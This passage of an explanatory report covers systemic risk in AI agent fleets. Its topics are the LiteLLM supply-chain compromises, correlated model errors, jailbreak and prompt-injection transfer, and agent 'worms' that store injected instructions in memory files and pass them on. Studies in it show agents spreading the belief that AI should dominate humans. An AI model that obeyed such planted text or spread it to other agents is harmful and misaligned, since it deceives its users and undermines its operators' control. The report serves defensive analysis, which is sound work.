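PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that time. Nobody has published the number of machines that installed and ran the malware, and it could be far lower. Automated build systems may download a new copy for every job, so one busy company can account for thousands of downloads. But a company can also download a package once and copy it to many machines. Users whose installations were set to use a specific earlier version were safe, including users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the gateway. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and took the latest.

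Confirmed victims are much rarer. SANS Internet Storm Center identifies the recruiting startup Mercor as the first organisation to acknowledge a breach publicly. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, though it had no obvious way to count the others. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) later confirmed that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. The malicious releases had been removed from PyPI days before 30 March, but their removal did not end the access they had already provided.

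Australian police charged two men in August over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and other tools. In ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the press conference, police estimate that the malicious code "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations and that over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data were stolen. These figures cover the whole campaign, so LiteLLM's share is smaller. According to SANS, the extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor alone, more than ten times the police minimum for all victims. Mercor's notice doesn't confirm that claim.

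### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March and began signing its Docker images. Seven months later, the new system published malware of its own.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second compromise to 27 May, when someone at the company put a file containing a master key into a public code repository. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The key belonged to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote changes to LiteLLM's code and proposed them for review. The agents needed only permission to propose changes, but the platform held a token for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.

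An attacker used the master key on 10 October and took the owner's token. Over the next 11 days, the attacker collected two engineers' tokens and submitted an ordinary proposal to redirect the release system to a malicious repository. When the proposal wasn't approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

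In March the attackers bypassed the release system, which left a discrepancy that a careful user could have spotted. In October LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A valid signature shows that a file came from the right release system, so it gives no warning once an attacker controls that system.

The compromised LiteLLM release went out at 4:40 a.m. California time. It was available on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon logins. Criminals use such accounts to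 run models at the owner's expense.

| LiteLLM compromise | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Machines that ran the malware | Unknown | Unknown |
| Organisations publicly confirming a breach | Mercor was the first | None by 26 October |

### Why a shared component attracts attackers

Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board, argue that a widely shared model is dangerous when it fails and also more likely to be attacked. They reason that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the size of the fleet using the model, while the cost of the attack stays the same.

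Let *N* be the number of agents that share a component, *v* the value to the attacker of controlling one agent, *p* the chance that an attack on the component succeeds, and *C* its cost. The attacker's expected profit is

*pvN* − *C*

and the attack pays once *N* exceeds *C*/(*pv*). Suppose that access to one agent is worth $20, and that an attack costs $50,000 and works half the time. It then pays against any fleet of more than 5,000 agents. Against 10,000 agents the expected profit is $50,000, and against 100,000 it is $950,000, so a fleet ten times as large is worth nineteen times as much to attack. If each agent had its own separate defences and each break-in cost $50,000, nobody would bother for $20.

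Doubling the size of a fleet doubles the damage from a bad update but doesn't make bad updates more frequent. Attackers, however, have a reason to try more often as the value of a successful attack grows. If the number of attempts rises in proportion to that value, doubling the fleet doubles both the number of successful attacks and the damage from each, so the expected loss quadruples.

Nagaraj and Lee express this with the "systemic floor", the part of a fleet's risk that remains however large the fleet becomes, because one event hits all its members. The floor stays constant as the fleet grows if accidents are the only risk, but it rises if both premises hold. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so evidence for the premises has to come from actual breaches.

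### Does the prize grow with the fleet?

Thieves who collect credentials gain more from a larger fleet, though their gain probably grows more slowly than the fleet. Spread evenly over 1,000 organisations, the police estimates for TeamPCP come to 500 credentials and 300 megabytes of data each. That is plenty of credentials but not much data, which suggests that the group had far more access than it had time to use. It could sell the unused access, which an Australian police commander listed among the things such a group might do, but buyers pay less for credentials that the victims may soon cancel. Automation would bring the thieves' gain closer to proportional to the size of the fleet. The October attacker's quick testing of stolen Amazon logins is a small step in that direction.

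A larger fleet also contains more people who might notice something. If each installation of a malicious release has the same small chance of leading to a report, the average number of installations before the first report is the same for any fleet, because a larger fleet reaches that number sooner. Only the number between the report and the removal grows with the fleet. In March, PyPI got its first report of the malicious LiteLLM releases after 79 minutes and removed them about 73 minutes later. At a steady rate of downloads, about 62,000 came before the report and 57,000 after it. If LiteLLM had been ten times as popular, the first figure would have been roughly the same and the second would have risen to 570,000, so the total would have grown only about fivefold. If the malware is so quiet that nobody notices it, this limit disappears and the attacker's gain is again proportional to the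 size of the fleet.

Some attackers don't want to compromise every system they can reach. The group that had Microsoft's signing key could have targeted an enormous number of mailboxes but chose those of about 500 people. A service's value to a spy depends more on who uses it than on how many people do, though a service that everyone uses will include the spy's targets. For an attacker who wants to cause disruption, doubling the number of compromised systems may more than double the damage, because a large enough attack overwhelms the victim's repair crew.

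### Does the cost stay the same?

In most of these cases, the effort needed for the breach depended little on how many systems it exposed. Azdoufal would have done the same work to reach seven vacuums as 7,000. Moltbook's database would have been just as open with fewer agents in it, and LiteLLM's forgotten key was available to anyone who found it until the company took down the public file.

New targets may even have become easier for TeamPCP to compromise as the campaign grew. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of a cycle in which the group plants malware in a tool that programmers use, steals their credentials, and uses some of those credentials to plant malware in further tools. The group compromised LiteLLM this way, with a token stolen from Trivy's users. A popular tool is therefore worth attacking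 for the access it gives to other tools as well as for its own users.

However, these cases are a biased sample. Attacks that need few resources succeed more often than those that need many, and a company that repels an attack on its signing keys rarely reports it publicly. Large operators also have more money for defence and more to lose, so attacking them should take somewhat more resources. Microsoft is very large, and the group that used its key was probably well funded.

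The argument can still hold, because it doesn't need the cost to be constant. If the prize grows as *N* to the power *a* and the cost as *N* to the power *b*, large fleets become more attractive whenever *a* is greater than *b*. For example, attackers would still prefer large fleets if the prize grew only as *N*^0.7 and their costs as *N*^0.3. For open-source gateways such as LiteLLM, which a small company maintains and many others install, the cost of an attack probably grows much more slowly than the prize. This is less clear for the weights and signing keys of the largest providers.

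## Shared weaknesses and when different models help

An attacker can compromise many systems without controlling any component they share. Suppose 10,000 warehouse robots each carry their own copy of one vision program and never communicate. An attacker who finds a printed pattern that makes one robot misread a shelf label can probably fool the other 9,999 with the same pattern.

A population of systems with the same weakness is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. One breach of a shared gateway affects every agent behind it, but one repair protects them all. When robots run separate copies, an attacker needs time to get the exploit to each one. The owner also has to repair each robot, and any that are missed stay exposed.

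Systems can share a weakness even if they don't run the same program. Hacker and colleagues use the term "multi-model systemic risk" for the risk that separate models fail together because their training data or architectures are similar. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even models from different developers may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

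### From Windows to AI agents

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on most personal computers. They concluded that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*), for reasons "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming" (quoted by the digital-rights group EDRi). Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, dismissed him over the report, saying he had released it without approval. About two years later, Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the group had invented nothing and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word "monoculture", in 1997.

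Microsoft kept its market share but made copies of Windows less alike. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced code scrambling for Windows Vista in March 2006, and that Geer felt "total vindication". This scrambling puts parts of a program at different memory addresses on each machine, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails on most machines. It does not protect against flaws that an attacker can exploit without knowing any addresses.

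Kleinberg and Raghavan later applied the idea to decisions. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off if every firm uses it, because the firms then all make the same mistakes. AI agents have both this problem and the one Geer and colleagues described, since they make decisions and also hold credentials that an attacker can use.

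### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a common shock

A common shock is one event that harms many members of a fleet at once because they share a component or a weakness. Common shocks create the systemic floor, and Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents does not lower it. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

Each agent loses *μ* on average from its own accidents, which are independent of other agents' accidents. It also loses *M* if the common shock occurs, which happens with probability *p*.

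As the fleet grows, the average loss from the agents' own accidents settles at *μ*, just as the share of heads settles at a half over many coin tosses. The loss from the shock doesn't average out, because the shock hits either every agent or none. The average loss in a very large fleet is therefore either *μ* without a shock or *M* + *μ* with one.

Finally, take the worst fraction *q* of outcomes. If the shock is rarer than *q*, every outcome with a shock falls inside that fraction and fills *p*/*q* of it. The expected shortfall is therefore

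*Mp*/*q* + *μ*

whereas the ordinary expected loss is *Mp* + *μ*. The number of agents appears in neither formula.

Suppose a shock that disables the whole fleet has a 1% chance of occurring each day, and nothing else goes wrong. In 1,000 typical days, ten have a shock, so the expected daily loss is 1% of the fleet. The worst 2.5% of days are 25 days, of which ten have a total loss and 15 have none, so the average loss across them is 40% of the fleet. The table compares this with a fleet in which each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing each day.

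| Agents in the fleet | Worst 2.5% of days, independent failures | Worst 2.5% of days, one common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% of the fleet | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02% | 40% |

The expected loss is 1% in every row and both columns.

Nagaraj and Lee checked their formula with a simulation. They assumed a 3% chance of a shock, and set the loss from a shock at 1 and the loss from individual accidents at 0.15. For the worst 5% of outcomes, the formula gives a loss of 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18 across all outcomes. Simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how often real shocks happen.

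An operator can lower the result by making the shock less likely, less harmful, or able to reach fewer agents. Using a second model could reduce the number of agents the shock reaches, but only if the two models don't fail together.

### Do separately built versions fail separately?

Engineers asked this about ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

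In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

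Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Their result therefore means we can't multiply the versions' failure rates to get the chance that both fail, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

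In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups and had each write the missile program once. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the same number of random inputs as in 1986, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

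Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and under several harnesses.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful, but much of the improvement comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173.

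The published counts also imply that roughly 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If a group of three includes at least two of those programs, they outvote a correct third and the group fails on all 419. Nearly a third of the groups are like this. Voting therefore protects well against rare faults but poorly against common ones.

### How often language models make the same mistake

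*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. One dataset covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

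Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. Accurate models also had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to find two good models that fail differently. One pair from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

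However, comparing models with random guessing can overstate how much they have in common. People who write exam questions choose wrong options that look right, so two people answering independently will often pick the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture can "virtually disappear" depending on what the analyst counts as independent and which models and questions are included. The 60% figure therefore shows that wrong answers cluster, but it doesn't measure how much of the clustering comes from the models and how much from the questions.

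*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with human forecasters instead. GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. These models are now old, but newer ones may well be no more diverse, since more accurate models were also more similar in Kim and colleagues' data.

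Such errors also weaken the common safeguard of using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one model writes a program, defends it and tests it. A type of flaw that the model doesn't recognise can then pass through all three stages.

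### Whether attacks transfer between models

Shared errors are accidental, whereas an attacker looks for particular inputs that cause harm. An exploit made for one system transfers if it also works against a different one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection, using material such as emails and code files. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply concealed it. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

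The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The attacks' success on other models varied widely. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to fool, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

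The upper figures are about as high as transfer could go, because many attacks don't work every time even on the model they were made for. The transfer rates were probably raised because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, but a real attacker can do the same. In one cluster, 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier competition, in which one injection, with small changes, worked in 45–58% of the test scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on two models from other companies.

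Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical exploits, which target one implementation and often fail on another, from pretexts, which are false stories that make a harmful request look authorised. Because a pretext targets the task, they see no reason to expect it to transfer poorly. The competition results support this view for pretexts strong enough to fool the best models, but not for weak ones.

Some of the transfer comes from how models represent text internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) across all 380 pairings of 20 open models. The more alike two models' internal representations were, the better a jailbreak's success on one predicted its success on the other.

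Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied where these similarities come from. They took 75 small base models, three for each of 25 training datasets, and made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models, 20 times each.

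| What two models had in common | Correlation between the prompts that worked | Chance that a reliable jailbreak was also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate base models | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither the data nor the base model | 0.779 | 59% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it works at least nine times in ten. Training a new base model made much more difference than changing the data. The same attack template was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs with separate base models.

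This offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one template that works, not the best one. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained separately on the same data, and 8% less often on one trained separately on different data. All 150 models had the same safety training and were far smaller than commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to a pair such as Claude and Gemini. But they do suggest that giving each customer a slightly different version of one base model, as a counterpart to Vista's scrambling, would provide very little protection.

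Developers can also make separate models more alike by training them on the output of the same stronger model, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's output, and to 3.8 after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's. For six models, mostly from Qwen, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. The search used can miss a better attack, so the true numbers may be lower.

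In a third group, made up of ten small models, distillation reduced this collective measure by 15% but the models' individual resistance by only 5%. A company that tests each model separately would therefore miss most of the change.

### Three weaknesses below the model

Two fleets that use different models can still share weaknesses in the software around those models. Three recent cases involved copied code, many installations of one program, and separate programs that use the same mathematics.

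**ShadowMQ.** Serving software has to pass data between machines. In 2024 the security firm Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack did this with a Python function that rebuilds objects from incoming data and can run any code hidden in that data. Meta replaced the function. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* reports that Oligo then found the same flaw in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and in vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max, because programmers had copied the code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) also lists Microsoft among the affected companies. An operator that ran vLLM and kept SGLang as an alternative would have had the flaw in both. Oligo disclosed ShadowMQ as research, and it is unclear whether anyone exploited it.

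The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, shipped fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws got out early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation by 26 October.

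**Cryptography.** On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Two companies can write encryption software independently and without mistakes, and still have the same weakness if they use the same algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), from the news site The Record, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency found the discovery valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat.

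A second language model would not have helped with any of the three repairs, which differ greatly in size. To fix ShadowMQ, a handful of projects had to make a change and their users then had to update. The PHP flaws needed an update on every affected site. A weak algorithm has to be replaced in every program that uses it, and often in the programs that communicate with those.

### When a second model reduces risk

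Whether a second model helps depends on how the operator uses it. An arrangement that protects against outages can increase exposure to attacks, and vice versa.

| Arrangement | If one model is down | If an attack fools one model |
|---|---|---|
| Each model runs half the fleet | Half the agents stop | Half the agents are exposed |
| The second model is on standby | Agents switch and carry on | All agents are exposed while they use that model |
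| Both models must approve an action | All agents stop acting | The other model may block the action |

If the fleet has a 1% daily chance of a total shock, splitting it equally among several models, each with its own independent 1% chance, makes a total loss much rarer.

| Number of models | Chance of losing the whole fleet in a day | Average loss on the worst 2.5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 40% |
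| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | 26% |
| Ten | Negligible | 12% |

The expected loss stays at 1% throughout. Using two models doesn't change the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days either, because shocks are half as large but nearly twice as frequent, and all of them fall within those days. The benefit is that most shocks hit only half the fleet, which a repair crew or a manual fallback may be able to handle. This benefit shrinks quickly if the models share weaknesses. If a tenth of the shocks hit both models, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Splitting the fleet between models also slows an outbreak by lowering the chance that an exploit transfers from one agent to the next.

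A standby model helps during a provider's outage, but it can make an attack easier. In the injection competition, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. A fleet that switches from the more resistant model to the less resistant one during an outage becomes more vulnerable just when its operators are busy, and an attacker who can cause the switch can choose when that happens. A standby from another provider also needs its own credentials and exposes the fleet's data to a second company. Operators should therefore test a standby against attacks as carefully as they test the main model, in addition to checking that it responds.

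Requiring two approvals reduces the number of successful attacks, but by less than multiplying the two models' small attack success rates would suggest. If an attack has already fooled Claude Opus 4.5, the transfer figures imply that a second model from the competition would stop it between 19% and 56% of the time. This second check is worth having for large payments or deletions, where a delay does little harm. For a robot that must act within a second, or for an action that is itself a safety measure, the check adds another way for the action to be blocked, which may do more harm than the attack.

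A check that doesn't use a language model is more likely to fail differently. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios, warns that a shared model could turn the agents' apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several families, together with fixed mathematical methods that don't depend on a language model. A rule that rejects any payment above $1,000 has the same advantage, because text in an email can't override it. The rule can still have bugs, and it stops only what its author foresaw.

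### What different harnesses change

The harness controls what text a model sees and what happens to its output, so two agents with the same model can respond very differently to the same attack. If the model accepts a false instruction to send money, an agent whose harness can make payments will send the money, but one without that ability will only produce a draft.

The harness also affects how much protection a second model's approval provides. A malicious email can fool both models if both read it. If the harness shows the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed action, the attacker's text is much less likely to reach it. Two copies of one model arranged this way could be safer than two different models that both read the email, though the reviewer may lack the context to recognise a subtle error.

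There is less evidence about harnesses than about models. Dziemian and colleagues tested agents in three settings. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% when it called tools directly. The most successful strategies also differed almost completely between settings. But the tasks and harmful actions differed too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

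In the missile experiment, the comparison includes only pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different harnesses and 65% of pairs from the same harness. Even this small difference may not be due to the harnesses, since most of them ran only their own company's models. A harness would also have been unlikely to prevent the main fault, which was a misunderstanding of geometry.

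A different harness is most useful against flaws in the harness, such as a bug in how it checks permissions or a poisoned update. Adding a second model behind the same harness leaves all of those flaws in place. A second harness avoids them, even with the same model, unless the programmers of the two harnesses copied code or used the same libraries. But it is also another program to update and another set of credentials to protect. For a small team that struggles to keep one harness up to date, a second one will probably add more risk than it removes.

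## Spread from one agent to another

Using several models and harnesses limits how many agents one exploit can compromise. But agents read each other's messages, files and posts, so an attacker who has compromised one agent may be able to reach others through it.

In contagion, each compromised system exposes others. Contagion can start with any agent and grows in rounds, unlike a common shock, which reaches every exposed agent from one source whether or not the agents communicate. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.8 others, the total grows from one to about 41 after five rounds and about 800 after ten.

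Contagion starts slowly, which gives an operator some time to notice. But there is often no central component to repair, and an agent can pick up the same instruction again from a neighbour after its owner has cleaned it.

Common shocks and contagion can also reinforce each other, as when TeamPCP used credentials stolen through one poisoned tool to poison the next.

### How a message becomes a stored instruction

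A malicious instruction normally disappears once the harness drops the message containing it from the conversation. But long-running agents keep notes, and an instruction can last indefinitely if it gets into these or any other part of an agent's durable state (the memory, configuration, learned skills or weights that survive a restart).

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) breaks this process into a write, a later read and an action. An agent in a group chat reads an outsider's message and saves it, or a summary of it, in a file such as a to-do list. Later the harness loads the file into the model's input, when a session starts or when the agent wakes on a schedule to check for pending work. The model cannot reliably tell that the text came from an outsider, so it may treat the text as the agent's own plan. If the plan includes sending a similar message to the group, other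 agents read that message and the process starts again.

Each step uses an ability that the agent needs for ordinary work. Zha and Wang switched these abilities off in one harness. When the agent couldn't send messages, the instruction stayed in its files but didn't spread. Turning off file writing kept the agent from saving the instruction, but it could still pass it on. Only settings too restrictive for normal work prevented both. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because a saved instruction does nothing until a model reads it.

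Attackers have used the state that coding agents keep between sessions in a real outbreak, though they relied on ordinary code instead of persuasion. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised about 323 packages in the npm code registry in May 2026. It added start-up commands to the settings of coding agents and code editors. These commands ran the malware again and searched the machine for other projects to copy the same settings into. Replacing the model or deleting the conversation would not have removed the commands.

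### Worms that spread through OpenClaw and similar harnesses

In the early Morris II study, which Matsuoka summarises, a prompt in one email got AI email assistants to copy it into further emails.

More recent experiments use agents with far more authority. OpenClaw is an open-source harness with more than 40,000 active installations, which people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of it on an isolated test system. A compromised agent tried to pass an instruction to a new agent by messaging it directly, sharing a link to a web page, or recommending a skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities). A trial counted as successful only if the new agent saved the instruction in its configuration, carried it out after a restart, and passed it on in a routine conversation.

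Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate depended heavily on the model, and on whether the compromised agent could try again after a refusal.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In a separate set of 90 tests, the saved instruction survived five restarts every time.

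Zhang and colleagues also let the instruction travel along chains of up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps with skills, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with direct messages. Direct messages spread less far because each agent reworded the text, so it gradually became vaguer and less authoritative. A web page or skill stays the same, but every agent in the chain depends on one central copy. Removing that copy would stop further spread by that route, but agents already compromised would stay compromised.

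Blocking harmful commands did not stop the spread. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands agents could run, none of the attack's commands ran, but 75% of agents still saved the instruction and 70% passed it on. These agents appear unaffected but may pass the instruction to an agent with more authority. In Zha and Wang's demonstration, an agent limited to files and messages passed an instruction to an agent that could run code, which then carried it out.

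Running the tools in a sandbox, a temporary environment that the harness discards after the session, cut the success rate to zero because nothing the agent wrote there reached its real configuration. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 published OpenClaw configurations and found that none had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical users, but the finding suggests that the sandbox is rarely used.

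Instructions can also cross from one harness to another. Zha and Wang tested three open-source harnesses, which they don't name because the maintainers are still fixing the flaws. One message from an ordinary account started a three-step chain in each harness, and another three-step chain ran between different harnesses. Nobody had to click anything or approve a step. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their attack to a second harness, Hermes Agent. It succeeded there 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

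Zha and Wang report a 100% success rate for both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. Both models are also old. Their study is good evidence that such chains are possible but gives little indication of how often they would succeed. The test channels in both studies were much quieter than real ones, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and a person might notice a strange request.

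### The effect of a short warning

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether agents spread beliefs and instructions through conversation. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started with a belief and an instruction to spread it, and could only send messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI should dominate humans.

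Harmless beliefs spread from agent to agent with nearly every model. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other agent, the beliefs rarely reached the rest of the team.

The other setting was a chain of brief meetings between two agents. After each meeting the harness erased the conversation, so an instruction could spread further only if the new agent had saved it in a file. The researchers had another model produce variations of each text over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. They found texts that spread instructions for four actions, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The average infection rate dropped slightly at the second step, then stayed almost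 constant along the chain.

Where an agent saved the text strongly affected how often it compromised the next agent. In 88% of cases, the agent saved it in a file that the harness loads into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. These agents compromised the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved the text in an ordinary file compromised the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the text at their next meeting.

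Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this setting too, deleting the text from its own files and warning the other agent. GPT-5.4 had resisted the belief in AI dominance but was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's resistance to one kind of text is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt cut the spread to near zero. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), the researchers then tried for 15 generations to breed a text that could overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one step. Some warned agents persuaded compromised ones to clean their files.

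Written rules worked much less well in the AgentWorm experiments. The strictest rules forbade agents to change their own configuration on instructions from messages, web pages or skills, but reduced the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. For direct messages, the route closest to the Anthropic and EPFL set-up, the rate fell from 59% to 35%. The two studies used almost entirely different models, which may explain much of the gap. The rules were also worded differently, and the AgentWorm attacker could try three times. Neither study tested the other's wording, so the short warning may not give every OpenClaw agent near-total protection.

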